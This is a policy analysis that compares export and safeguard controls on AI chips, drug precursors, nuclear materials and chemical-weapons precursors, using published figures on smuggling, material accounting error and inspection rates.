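Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Four quarters at that rate would come to about $430 billion. Both figures include networking equipment and ordinary processors as well as AI accelerators, but exclude chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Very little of the growth depends on China. Mint's *Nvidia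 Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion in total revenue next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

Epoch AI is the best source for quantities. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The stock tripled that year, which implies that about 13.3 million were sold during 2025. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cover the five largest chip designers, and most of the 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. They do not account for chips that owners have retired, which probably matters little when the stock is growing so fast.

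Epoch AI bases its estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025 on indictments and press reports, and gives it a 90 percent range from 189,000 to 1.29 million. Subtracting the smuggled chips from the year's sales leaves about 12.8 million, or 27 lawful units for each smuggled one. The range for smuggling alone puts the ratio anywhere from 9 to 69. (Huawei's chips are in the sales total though US rules don't control their sale, but they were only about 3 percent of late-2025 shipments.)

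The ratio falls to about 5 if we also count unmet demand by adding the two million H200s that Chinese buyers had on order in January 2026, each about as fast as an H100 on paper. This figure is rough because buyers may have padded their orders and expected delivery in 2026, when lawful sales were larger.

### How many chips would be enough

AI chips have no agreed significant quantity, partly because they aren't used up. Given a suitable task, 50,000 chips can do in two months about what 100,000 do in one, whereas a bomb-maker who has four kilograms of plutonium and needs eight can't make up the difference by waiting. Any threshold for chips would therefore need a time limit as well as a number, and it would also depend on how well the chips were connected.

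Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough. OpenAI's total computing capacity was about that size at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also says that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so this cluster could probably support a few.

We can now work out two different shares of the world's stock at the end of 2025:

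- All chips smuggled into China by then: 660,000 / 20 million = 3.3 percent. The range for smuggling gives 1.5 to 8 percent.
- The assumed cluster: 100,000 / 20 million = 0.5 percent, or 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the chips that were running.

The corresponding shares of 2025 sales are 3.6 percent for that year's smuggling and 0.75 percent for the cluster.

Smugglers supplied enough chips for six such clusters by the central estimate, and for nearly three by the low estimate. But that doesn't mean anyone in China built one from smuggled chips. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

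The cluster made up about 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2024, and the stock then tripled, which made a cluster of that size easier to hide. But if the control is meant to stop a rival from matching OpenAI, the harmful quantity grew even faster than the market. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, or from about 6 percent of the world's stock to nearly 9, so a cluster large enough to match it became harder to hide.

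### The figures side by side

The table lists stocks and annual flows in separate columns. The nuclear stocks come from IPFM, the drug precursor figures from INCB, and the chip quantities and ownership from Epoch AI. The chip value is Nvidia's revenue as reported by Tom's Hardware. Ratios and shares are calculated from those figures.

| Input | Lawful stock | Lawful flow per year | Value per year | Producers and users | Illicit demand per year | Lawful-to-illicit ratio | Sufficiency share |
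|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian HEU | 0.42 t in German research reactors (2024) | | | | | | 6–30% of German stock |
| Separated civilian plutonium | 140.9 t in Britain; 66.1 t owned by Russia (2024) | | | | | | 0.006% of British stock |
| Low-enriched reactor fuel | | | | | | | |
| Thiodiglycol | | | | | | | |
| Phosgene | | | | | | | |
| Acetic anhydride | | 0.8 billion litres, cross-border only (2023–24) | | 28 exporting and 88 importing countries and territories | 44,000–347,000 litres, Afghan and Burmese heroin only (2023) | 2,300–18,000 | 0.006–0.04% of flow |
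| Pseudoephedrine and ephedrine | | 1,800 t, cross-border only (2023–24) | | 44 exporting and 179 importing countries and territories | At least 15 t, from seizures (2023) | At most 120 | At least 0.8% of flow |
| AI accelerators | 20 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 12.8 million H100-equivalents (2025) | About $430 billion, Nvidia only (late-2026 rate) | Five main designers; five companies own 71% of stock | 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled; range 189,000–1.29 million (2025) | 27; range 9–69 | 0.5% of stock, for an assumed 100,000 |

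A figure may exist even where the table has an empty cell. Reactor fuel, for example, is an ordinary commercial product, as is thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in inks and dyes. Sales would be a poor measure of demand for phosgene, because plants often make and use it on the same site. The gap for illicit nuclear demand is different. In many years nobody may be trying to take material from civilian plants, and then the ratio of lawful to illicit demand has no finite value.

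The sufficiency shares for drug precursors are the reciprocals of the ratios. A bomb requires a minimum amount of material, but every litre of acetic anhydride can be used to make some heroin. The closest equivalent to a quantity that would defeat the control is therefore the total illicit demand.

### Market size and ratio give different rankings

The AI chip market is almost certainly the largest of these in dollars, though prices for the others are missing. To match the $430 billion a year for AI chips, internationally traded acetic anhydride would have to cost more than $500 a litre. Pseudoephedrine and ephedrine would have to cost nearly $240,000 a kilogram, or about $14 for the amount in a 60-milligram cold tablet. The table doesn't allow the same check for reactor fuel or phosgene, but it would be surprising if either market were close to that size.

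The lowest ratio for acetic anhydride, 2,300, is more than thirty times the highest estimate for chips. The gap is this large because barred demand for chips is itself a large commercial market, whereas a few tanker loads of acetic anhydride could supply much of the world's heroin production.

Pseudoephedrine could rank above or below chips. Its ratio would be 27, the same as for chips, if traffickers wanted about 67 tonnes a year, which is four or five times what authorities seized in 2023. If they wanted more, it would rank below chips, even though its market is far smaller.

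Market size is therefore a bad proxy for the ratio. There is little evidence on alarms for acetic anhydride, but what there is fits its high ratio. According to INCB, importing governments objected to 101 of the 2,239 notices for the chemical in 2023–24, mostly for administrative reasons.

### How far the result depends on the unit

Units matter most when comparing markets. Acetic anhydride is a much larger market than pseudoephedrine when measured in litres or tonnes. But the average acetic anhydride notice covers about 357,000 litres, while the average notice for pseudoephedrine or ephedrine covers about 330 kilograms. Officials therefore had to check 5,506 notices for pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, compared with 2,239 for acetic anhydride. If the work of running a control is mostly checking orders, pseudoephedrine takes more work to control.

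Large shipments can also make a small theft very harmful. In August 2024 thieves in the Netherlands took a tank container holding 27,000 litres of acetic anhydride, at least 40 percent of what the 2023 Afghan harvest required and possibly more than all of it. Police later recovered 15,000 litres. INCB could not link the theft to a particular drug.

Changing units makes less difference within the chip market, because lawful and illicit buyers want much the same product. Prosecutors say that about $2.5 billion of servers went through the Super Micro scheme, and Epoch AI estimates that these contained about 80,000 chips. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would have cost about $9 billion. That is around 4 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its late-2025 rate, close to the smuggled chips' 3.6 percent share of computing capacity. The comparison is rough because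 a server's price includes more than the amount Nvidia receives.

H100-equivalents are approximate. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, and warns that performance in practice can differ. Such differences could change the totals for Google's or Amazon's chips, but only a very large error would bring the chip ratio close to acetic anhydride's.

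The ratio can depend more on which market is counted than on the unit used. Cocaine producers use potassium permanganate, and INCB reports planned world trade of about 35,000 tonnes in the year to November 2023. Authorities seized 122 tonnes in 2022, which would make the ratio at most about 290. But Bolivia, Colombia and Peru, which grow the coca, together took less than 1 percent of world imports, or under 350 tonnes, and Colombia alone seized 117 tonnes. In these three countries, the ratio may have been below 3, although some of the seized chemical was probably home-made.

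The relevant stock of chips may also be smaller than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If smugglers mostly get their chips from smaller companies, the relevant stock is the remaining 29 percent, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips were about 11 percent of that.

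This less concentrated part of the market is now growing faster, at least for Nvidia. Its sales to AI cloud companies, industry and other enterprises almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71 percent to $60.1 billion. That raised the smaller buyers' share of data-centre revenue from about 31 to 44 percent. Most of these buyers are surely honest, but officials have many more companies to check for each billion dollars of sales.

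### When the lawful market is tiny

A control can fail even when the lawful market is small. ANPP, a precursor of the opioid fentanyl, has almost no use outside laboratories. Governments notified each other of shipments totalling 2 grams in the year to November 2024, so any order for a kilogram should look suspicious. Yet authorities seized more than 580 kilograms in 2023, nearly 300,000 times the notified amount. INCB suspects that traffickers get it from unregistered suppliers or a grey market outside official controls.

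NPP, another fentanyl precursor, has a modest lawful market, with 900 kilograms in planned trade over the same period, and INCB reports no notable seizures of it in 2023. Traffickers may prefer ANPP. But comparing the two chemicals gives a reason not to assume that a small lawful market is safe, because checks on lawful orders can stop only people who try to buy through lawful channels.

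## Inspection records: what nuclear accounting can detect as throughput grows

Nuclear inspectors check stocks rather than orders, so their records give the most direct test of the prediction that a theft of a given size becomes harder to detect as the flow of material grows. The prediction is right for the accounts alone. Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is the largest plant under IAEA safeguards that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. At its full design output, a yearly balance there would more likely than not miss the loss of enough plutonium for ten bombs. Inspectors have responded by monitoring the plant as well as checking its accounts, and governments have tried to reduce lawful demand for the most dangerous material.

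### How a material balance works

Inspectors divide a plant into areas and keep an account for each. At the end of a period, usually a year, the operator measures everything in the area and the inspectors check the measurements. The IAEA glossary then defines the discrepancy:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700, ships 690 and ends with 104. According to the books, it should have 110 kilograms, so 6 are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck to the inside of the pipes, or they may never have existed because an instrument read high.

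If the area holds only items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero. But a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and pumps the solution from tank to tank, so the operator has to estimate the plutonium from volumes and samples. Some discrepancy is then normal, and it can be positive or negative. In 2005 the books of Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai showed 0.6 kilograms more plutonium than they should have, according to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*.

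The error grows with throughput because each measurement is off by some percentage of what passes through. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1 percent for the whole material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.3 percent at a uranium fuel factory and 25 percent at a separate waste store. It set these values in the 1970s. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of reprocessing, found that the reprocessing figure had not changed between 1990 and 2001 and took this as a sign of little progress. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary still gives 1 percent.

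Inspectors also need a rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to raise an alarm. The IAEA's outside advisers recommend at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the discrepancy will exceed 1.645 standard deviations in only 5 percent of balances, so the alarm can go there. A true loss of exactly that size would set it off only half the time. To set it off 95 percent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. So:

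smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × *eL* = 3.29 × *eL*

Here *L* is the plant's throughput between two inventories and *e* is the standard deviation as a share of it.

### What a yearly balance would miss

Rokkasho's designers planned for the plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman treats 8 kilograms as about 0.1 percent of its yearly plutonium, which implies about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) gives a lower figure of 6.6 tonnes, from Japan's electricity companies. The operator doesn't expect to reach even the lower figure soon. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports a target of 400 tonnes of fuel, or 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, in the 2030 financial year.

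The table applies the formula to these figures and to two smaller plants, assuming a 1 percent error in each case. The smaller plants' sizes come from *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history sponsored by the US Energy Department. The Tokai figure assumes a full year's work at the plant's average plutonium yield.

| Plant | Plutonium per year | Smallest reliably detectable loss | In significant quantities | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
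|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany (closed 1990) | 0.3 t | 10 kg | 1.2 | 85% |
| Tokai | 0.69 t | 23 kg | 2.8 | 31% |
| Rokkasho, planned for 2030 | 3.2 t | 105 kg | 13 | 8% |
| Rokkasho, utilities' design figure | 6.6 t | 217 kg | 27 | 6% |
| Rokkasho, at 8 tonnes | 8 t | 263 kg | 33 | 6% |

A 6 percent chance of detection is almost useless, because the alarm would go off 5 percent of the time even if nobody had taken anything. Above a throughput of 8 / (3.29 × 0.01), or about 243 kilograms of plutonium a year, a yearly balance can no longer reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity, and even the small plant at Karlsruhe exceeded that throughput.

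Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990, and estimated that the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was and still is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by that goal. The agency had already conceded that accounting couldn't meet the goal, and had adopted a looser standard based on what its measurements could detect. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object that the agency loosened the standard to fit its safeguards instead of improving them. According to Lyman, the IAEA later seems to have dropped the looser standard as well.

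### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government said that 206 kilograms of plutonium, or about 25 significant quantities, were unaccounted for at Tokai since the plant opened in 1977. In April it cut the figure to 59 kilograms, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported, and blamed a computational error for the difference. The government now said that 106 kilograms had gone out with liquid waste, 12 had stayed in the fuel's metal cladding, and 29 had decayed into americium. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, since waste is one of the hardest things in the plant to measure.

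The Tokai figure compared the plutonium reactor owners calculated they had sent with what the plant measured on arrival, so it was not strictly material unaccounted for. Reactor calculations can be wrong, and Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found a different bias for each type of reactor. Some of the "missing" plutonium may therefore never have existed. The IAEA agreed Tokai had measured its past waste badly but said it was still confident nobody had diverted anything, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

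The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium by then, so the remaining discrepancy of 59 kilograms was about 0.9 percent of the total. That was enough plutonium for seven bombs, but it was within the 1 percent error the IAEA expects, so the accounts could not show whether any had been stolen.

A nearby plutonium fuel factory had worse trouble. By 1994 it couldn't account for 69 kilograms of plutonium, most of which seems to have been powder stuck inside the equipment. Measurements of the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. They asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms by late 1996.

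The most telling case is a leak at Thorp, a large British reprocessing plant, because the plutonium had actually left the tanks. A broken pipe let out solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The plant's accountants noticed an odd figure after eight months, and it took another month to establish that there was a leak. They still noticed before the safety staff did, because several safety instruments were malfunctioning. Lyman credits them for that, but points out that the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational four years earlier.

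### Watching the tanks as well as the books

Defenders of safeguards don't dispute the formula, but they answer that the IAEA never relies on a yearly balance alone. Inspectors put seals and cameras on storage areas, take their own samples, and record the levels in important tanks. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a tank when no transfer is due, the recorded level falls by the same amount whether the plant handles one tonne a year or eight.

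At Karlsruhe, inspectors followed 25 tanks on paper charts. Ehinger and Johnson note that the charts came from the operator's instruments, but that falsifying many charts consistently would have taken great effort. At Rokkasho, the IAEA identified just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels as relevant to safeguards, and inspectors watched three full calibration runs for the most important ones. Testing also revealed a design flaw in the tank where dissolved fuel is first measured accurately. Protective sheaths trapped air bubbles and made the pressure gauges read wrongly, so the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

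More frequent balances help too, because less plutonium passes through between counts. At Tokai, where the IAEA introduced monthly balances in 1991, the formula gives a detectable loss of about 2 kilograms a month. Monthly balances at Rokkasho's design rate would give 18 kilograms, more than two significant quantities. Weekly balances would reduce this to about 4 kilograms, which is why Miller thought they could catch an abrupt diversion.

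A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so for weekly balances inspectors have to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs. The 4-kilogram figure leaves out the error in those estimates. If each balance has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, weekly balances also produce two or three false alarms a year, compared with one every twenty years for annual balances. Setting the alarm high enough to keep the yearly rate at 5 percent raises the detectable loss to about 6 kilograms.

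Theft is harder to detect when it is spread over many weeks. If a thief takes 8 kilograms over a year, each week's loss is about 150 grams, far below the weekly error. Adding up the weeks reduces the smallest detectable yearly loss from 217 kilograms to about 30 if the errors are independent, but doesn't help if they all come from one badly calibrated tank.

A study published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, partly supports both sides. It looked at plants of different sizes, before anyone had built the largest. At up to about 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, inspectors could meet the goals for detecting abrupt diversion, and also those for slow diversion if designers added certain features. At 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms, they would need further capability. Extra measures therefore raise the limit on the plant size inspectors can handle to about six times what a yearly balance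 allows, but they don't remove it.

Kuperman and colleagues reply that cameras and seals can't cover the many pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant, so they can't replace better accounting. Lyman adds that the system at Rokkasho depends on the operator's full cooperation. The IAEA shares a laboratory there with the company it is inspecting. A government that wanted to divert plutonium would presumably be less helpful. This objection seems right for a state, but weaker for an employee stealing for himself, because his employer would want to catch him.

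Nobody has tested the arrangement at full scale, because Rokkasho has never entered commercial operation. A delay announced in 2024 was the 27th since construction began in 1993, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). Under the latest plan, the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes in the second half of the 2027 financial year.

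Large flows have probably been tolerable so far because so few plants have them. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants operating worldwide, only five of them commercial reprocessing plants. The IAEA can keep an inspector on every shift at Tokai, and it was able to spend two decades preparing for Rokkasho with a project team that reached about 35 people. It could not do this at five hundred small sites, even though each would have a smaller accounting error.

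The agency has also shifted some of its effort away from declared nuclear plants. If it concludes that a country has no secret plants, it may relax its checks at the declared ones, reasoning that diverted material would have to pass through a secret plant to become a weapon. It had done this in 47 countries by 2010. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors can find every secret plant, or that a diverter would have to process the material in the same country.

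### Shrinking the demand for bomb-grade uranium

Governments can also reduce lawful demand so that there is less material to watch, as they have done with highly enriched uranium (HEU). Research reactors, which make neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, once commonly ran on uranium enriched to 90 percent or more, and the United States and the Soviet Union exported both the reactors and the fuel. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to lower-enriched fuel. Its engineers developed denser fuels, which fit more uranium into the same space, so a reactor could keep most of its performance at under 20 percent enrichment.

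By the mid-2020s, more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants had converted from highly enriched uranium (HEU) or closed. That total slightly overstates the policy's effect, since some of the reactors were old and would have closed anyway. About 70 civilian research reactors were still using HEU in 2016, many of them in Russia. Some of the others are high-performance American and European reactors that need fuels still in development. In this rare case, governments made a control easier by removing the lawful buyers rather than checking them. They could do so because a substitute existed, the buyers were few, and most were public laboratories whose governments could pay for the change.

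### The isotope exemption

The medical isotope business shows that companies can win a concession even when their market is small. Hospitals use technetium-99m, which comes from molybdenum-99, in most nuclear-medicine scans. A handful of companies made molybdenum-99 by irradiating small HEU targets in reactors, and together they needed only a few tens of kilograms of HEU a year.

In 1992 Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) to foreign research reactors. A buyer could get the material only if no low-enriched alternative would work and the buyer promised to switch when one did. Isotope producers disliked this promise. In 2005 Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina added an amendment to that year's energy act that exempted producers in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Its supporters argued that the old conditions put patients' scans at risk. Molybdenum-99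 loses half its activity in under three days, so hospitals can't stockpile it to cover even a short interruption in supply.

This fits what James Q. Wilson called client politics, because a few companies gained a great deal while everyone else bore a slightly higher risk of nuclear theft. The industry's sales were tiny compared with a chipmaker's, but it was concentrated and had patients on its side. A larger number of companies making, say, industrial gauges from the same material would probably not have done as well.

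Congress reversed course at the end of 2012, when it passed the American Medical Isotopes Production Act. The act funded American isotope production without HEU and scheduled an export ban to begin seven years later. The government used an extension the act allowed, and the ban took effect in January 2022. By then most large producers had switched to low-enriched targets, and the last large Western one, in Belgium, finished switching in 2023. The concession thus lasted about sixteen years and ended once a substitute had left producers little reason to defend it.

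### High-assay fuel and the 20 percent line

Converting a research reactor usually means supplying it with uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. This is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, well above ordinary power-reactor fuel. The conversion programme therefore replaced a small demand for HEU with a small demand for HALEU. Few people worried about this until companies began to design power reactors that would use HALEU by the tonne.

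In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, a 2024 policy article in *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argue that the 20 percent enrichment line is in the wrong place. American officials concluded in 1954 that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could not make a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could if there was enough of it. They still allowed exports up to 20 percent, partly to keep down the cost of research reactors, on condition that the quantities stayed small. Later security rules kept the 20 percent line and exempted everything below it. Regulators judged that no single research reactor held enough to matter, and that thieves were unlikely to rob several at once.

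On this account, the line was safe because the market was tiny. Kemp and colleagues say that many of the new designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU, so one reactor might hold enough for a weapon. They want to limit power-reactor fuel to 10 to 12 percent enrichment. Above that, they would protect any quantity large enough to matter in the same way as HEU, with guards who can prevent a theft, not just detect it early.

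The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of diversion. It added that turning reactor fuel into a working explosive would be extremely difficult, and for some fuels impossible, and that the United States shouldn't change an international enrichment limit on its own. It called the article's claim that countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory. The point about acting alone is fair, because a lower American limit would achieve little if other suppliers kept selling at 19.75 percent. But the sixty-year record comes from the small quantities that Kemp and colleagues accept were fairly safe, so it is weak evidence about an industry a thousand times larger.

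In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) also find the weapons argument unconvincing. They say any limit should be set by weighing the proliferation risk against the loss to nuclear technology, which they consider real and meaningful. Kemp and colleagues expect only modest economic consequences for many designs. Outsiders can't settle whether a weapon is practical, because the question is partly classified. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said it was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the agency's head listed fuel quantity among the important factors, along with enrichment, fuel form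 and reactor type.

The amount of uranium a factory can handle before accounting can no longer reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity depends on the enrichment threshold. Below 20 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which at 19.75 percent means about 380 kilograms of uranium. With the 0.3 percent error that the IAEA expects at a uranium fuel factory, a yearly balance could reliably detect that loss until the factory handled about 38 tonnes a year. If the IAEA treated HALEU like HEU, a significant quantity would be 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and the limit would fall to about 13 tonnes a year.

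In 2018 the American nuclear industry's lobby asked the government to make more than 100 tonnes of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. A single factory handling that much would be well past either crossover. By the middle of 2025, the American enrichment company Centrus had delivered only about 900 kilograms to the Energy Department, less than 1 percent of what the lobby wanted for one year. But the plans have not been scaled back to match. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, reports that most of the reactors under development that don't use ordinary water cooling need HALEU, in amounts from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

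Demand for HALEU is growing, at least on paper, while civilian demand for HEU falls and large-scale reprocessing in Japan remains stalled. Governments are paying for much of the growth. In October 2020 the US Energy Department announced a cost-sharing programme worth up to $4 billion for two demonstration reactors that are planned to run on HALEU. Congress then provided $700 million to develop civilian HALEU supplies, and later another $2.72 billion for low-enriched uranium production, including HALEU. Britain also provides subsidies.

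This money also gives people a reason to defend the 20 percent line. Kemp and colleagues point out that many companies now count on HALEU and that the Energy Department, which funds them, has a conflict of interest in judging the risk. They call the matter urgent for the industry too, because a company that learns of a lower limit after designing its reactor will have to fight the limit or start again.

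## Treaty practice: how the Chemical Weapons Convention handles large commercial markets

Chemical companies helped write the limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention before it took effect, so most had little reason to fight them afterwards. In return, governments accepted a control that weakens as the lawful market grows. The convention is meant to deny people chemicals that have almost no buyers, but for chemicals that industry makes in bulk, it mostly requires yearly declarations and occasional inspections.

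### Lighter duties for larger markets

*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), gives the criteria for the convention's three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as VX. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 includes bulk chemicals such as phosgene. The treaty also covers plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals in bulk, because a government could convert some of these plants to make weapons.

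The table shows how much of a chemical a site can handle in a year before each duty applies. The Schedule 2 declaration limits come from the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The inspection limits for all chemicals outside Schedule 1 come from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

| Group | Site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Sales to non-members |
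|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g, for a research laboratory | Any declared site | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Banned |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Allowed |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Allowed |

Thiodiglycol is in the one-tonne group. Companies that make or use Schedule 2 chemicals must declare them. For Schedule 3, only the makers must declare their sites, so a factory can buy and use any amount without telling the inspectorate.

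The convention's declaration thresholds depend more on the size of a chemical's commercial market than on the harm it could do. A plant can make 29 tonnes of phosgene, a poison gas, in a year without declaring it. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The convention also exempts dilute mixtures. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing on US ratification, includes a statement by Senator Joe Biden, a supporter of the treaty. He said the proposed concentration cut-off for Schedule 3 chemicals was 30 percent, so makers of soap, cosmetics and food would have no duties under the treaty. The treaty's members later adopted that figure. Biden also listed industries that the rules leave out, including explosives makers, oil refineries, makers of plastics and synthetic fibres, and breweries.

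Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. Members can still lawfully sell them Schedule 3 chemicals, including bulk precursors, if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful. According to the inspectorate's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), seven members declared exports of four such chemicals to three non-members.

### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

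The schedules determine who has to report, while a separate rule, the general purpose criterion, determines what is illegal. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and policing. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) notes that the rule applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule.

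The criterion extends the ban to chemicals that nobody thought to list. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) calls epibatidine more toxic than VX and says that using any toxic chemical to kill people through its toxicity counts as using a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

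The convention also permits some uses of a chemical while banning others. At the end of 2024, 137 members had declared that they held riot control agents, mainly tear gases. Police may use them, but the convention forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples from battlefields in Ukraine.

American opponents of the treaty objected to this approach. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) complained that the treaty does not prohibit the poison gases phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The treaty does let companies keep making both, but a government that fills shells with either one violates it.

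The objection is stronger when it concerns evidence. A government has no innocent explanation for a tonne of undeclared VX, but a plastics plant has a legitimate reason to hold phosgene. The larger the lawful use, the larger a stock has to be before its size looks suspicious, so the "quantities" test helps inspectors least in the largest markets.

### One visit in 25 years

At the end of 2024, members had declared 5,502 industrial sites, of which 5,072 were liable to inspection. The inspectorate carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, the same number as in 2024. At that rate, each site liable to inspection would be visited about once every 25 years on average.

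| Group | Sites declared (end of 2024) | Liable to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 34 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

If inspectors picked Schedule 3 sites purely at random, about three in four would go a decade without a visit.

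The number of sites explains less frequent inspections only for the other chemical plants. Members have declared fewer Schedule 3 sites than Schedule 2 sites. To inspect Schedule 3 sites as often as Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW would need about 80 inspections a year instead of 10. Each Schedule 3 inspection took about ten inspector-days in 2024, so the increase would add roughly 700 inspector-days to the 2,223 that all industry inspections took that year. Inspecting the other chemical plants as often would add about 6,800 inspector-days and roughly quadruple the total.

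Phosgene makers are rarely inspected mainly because governments agreed to lenient rules for them. The treaty does not cover everyone who uses Schedule 3 chemicals, and the market would be much harder to inspect if it did.

The visits are also fairly shallow. Inspectors took samples at only 6 of the 200 inspections in 2024. They asked for more information in declarations after 108 inspections, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Three visits were to plants that turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in their declarations. The OPCW says the inspections recorded no "uncertainties", but the visits may not have been thorough enough to find any.

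Trade records show better how well the accounts work. When a chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries both declare it, and the two figures should agree. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies. Many are probably clerical, as when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January. But with about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals moving between countries that year, nobody could use these records to notice a few missing tonnes.

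Challenge inspections are a stronger tool, because a member can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can block one. No member had requested one by October 2025, so the strongest check on undeclared plants had not been tested in a real case.

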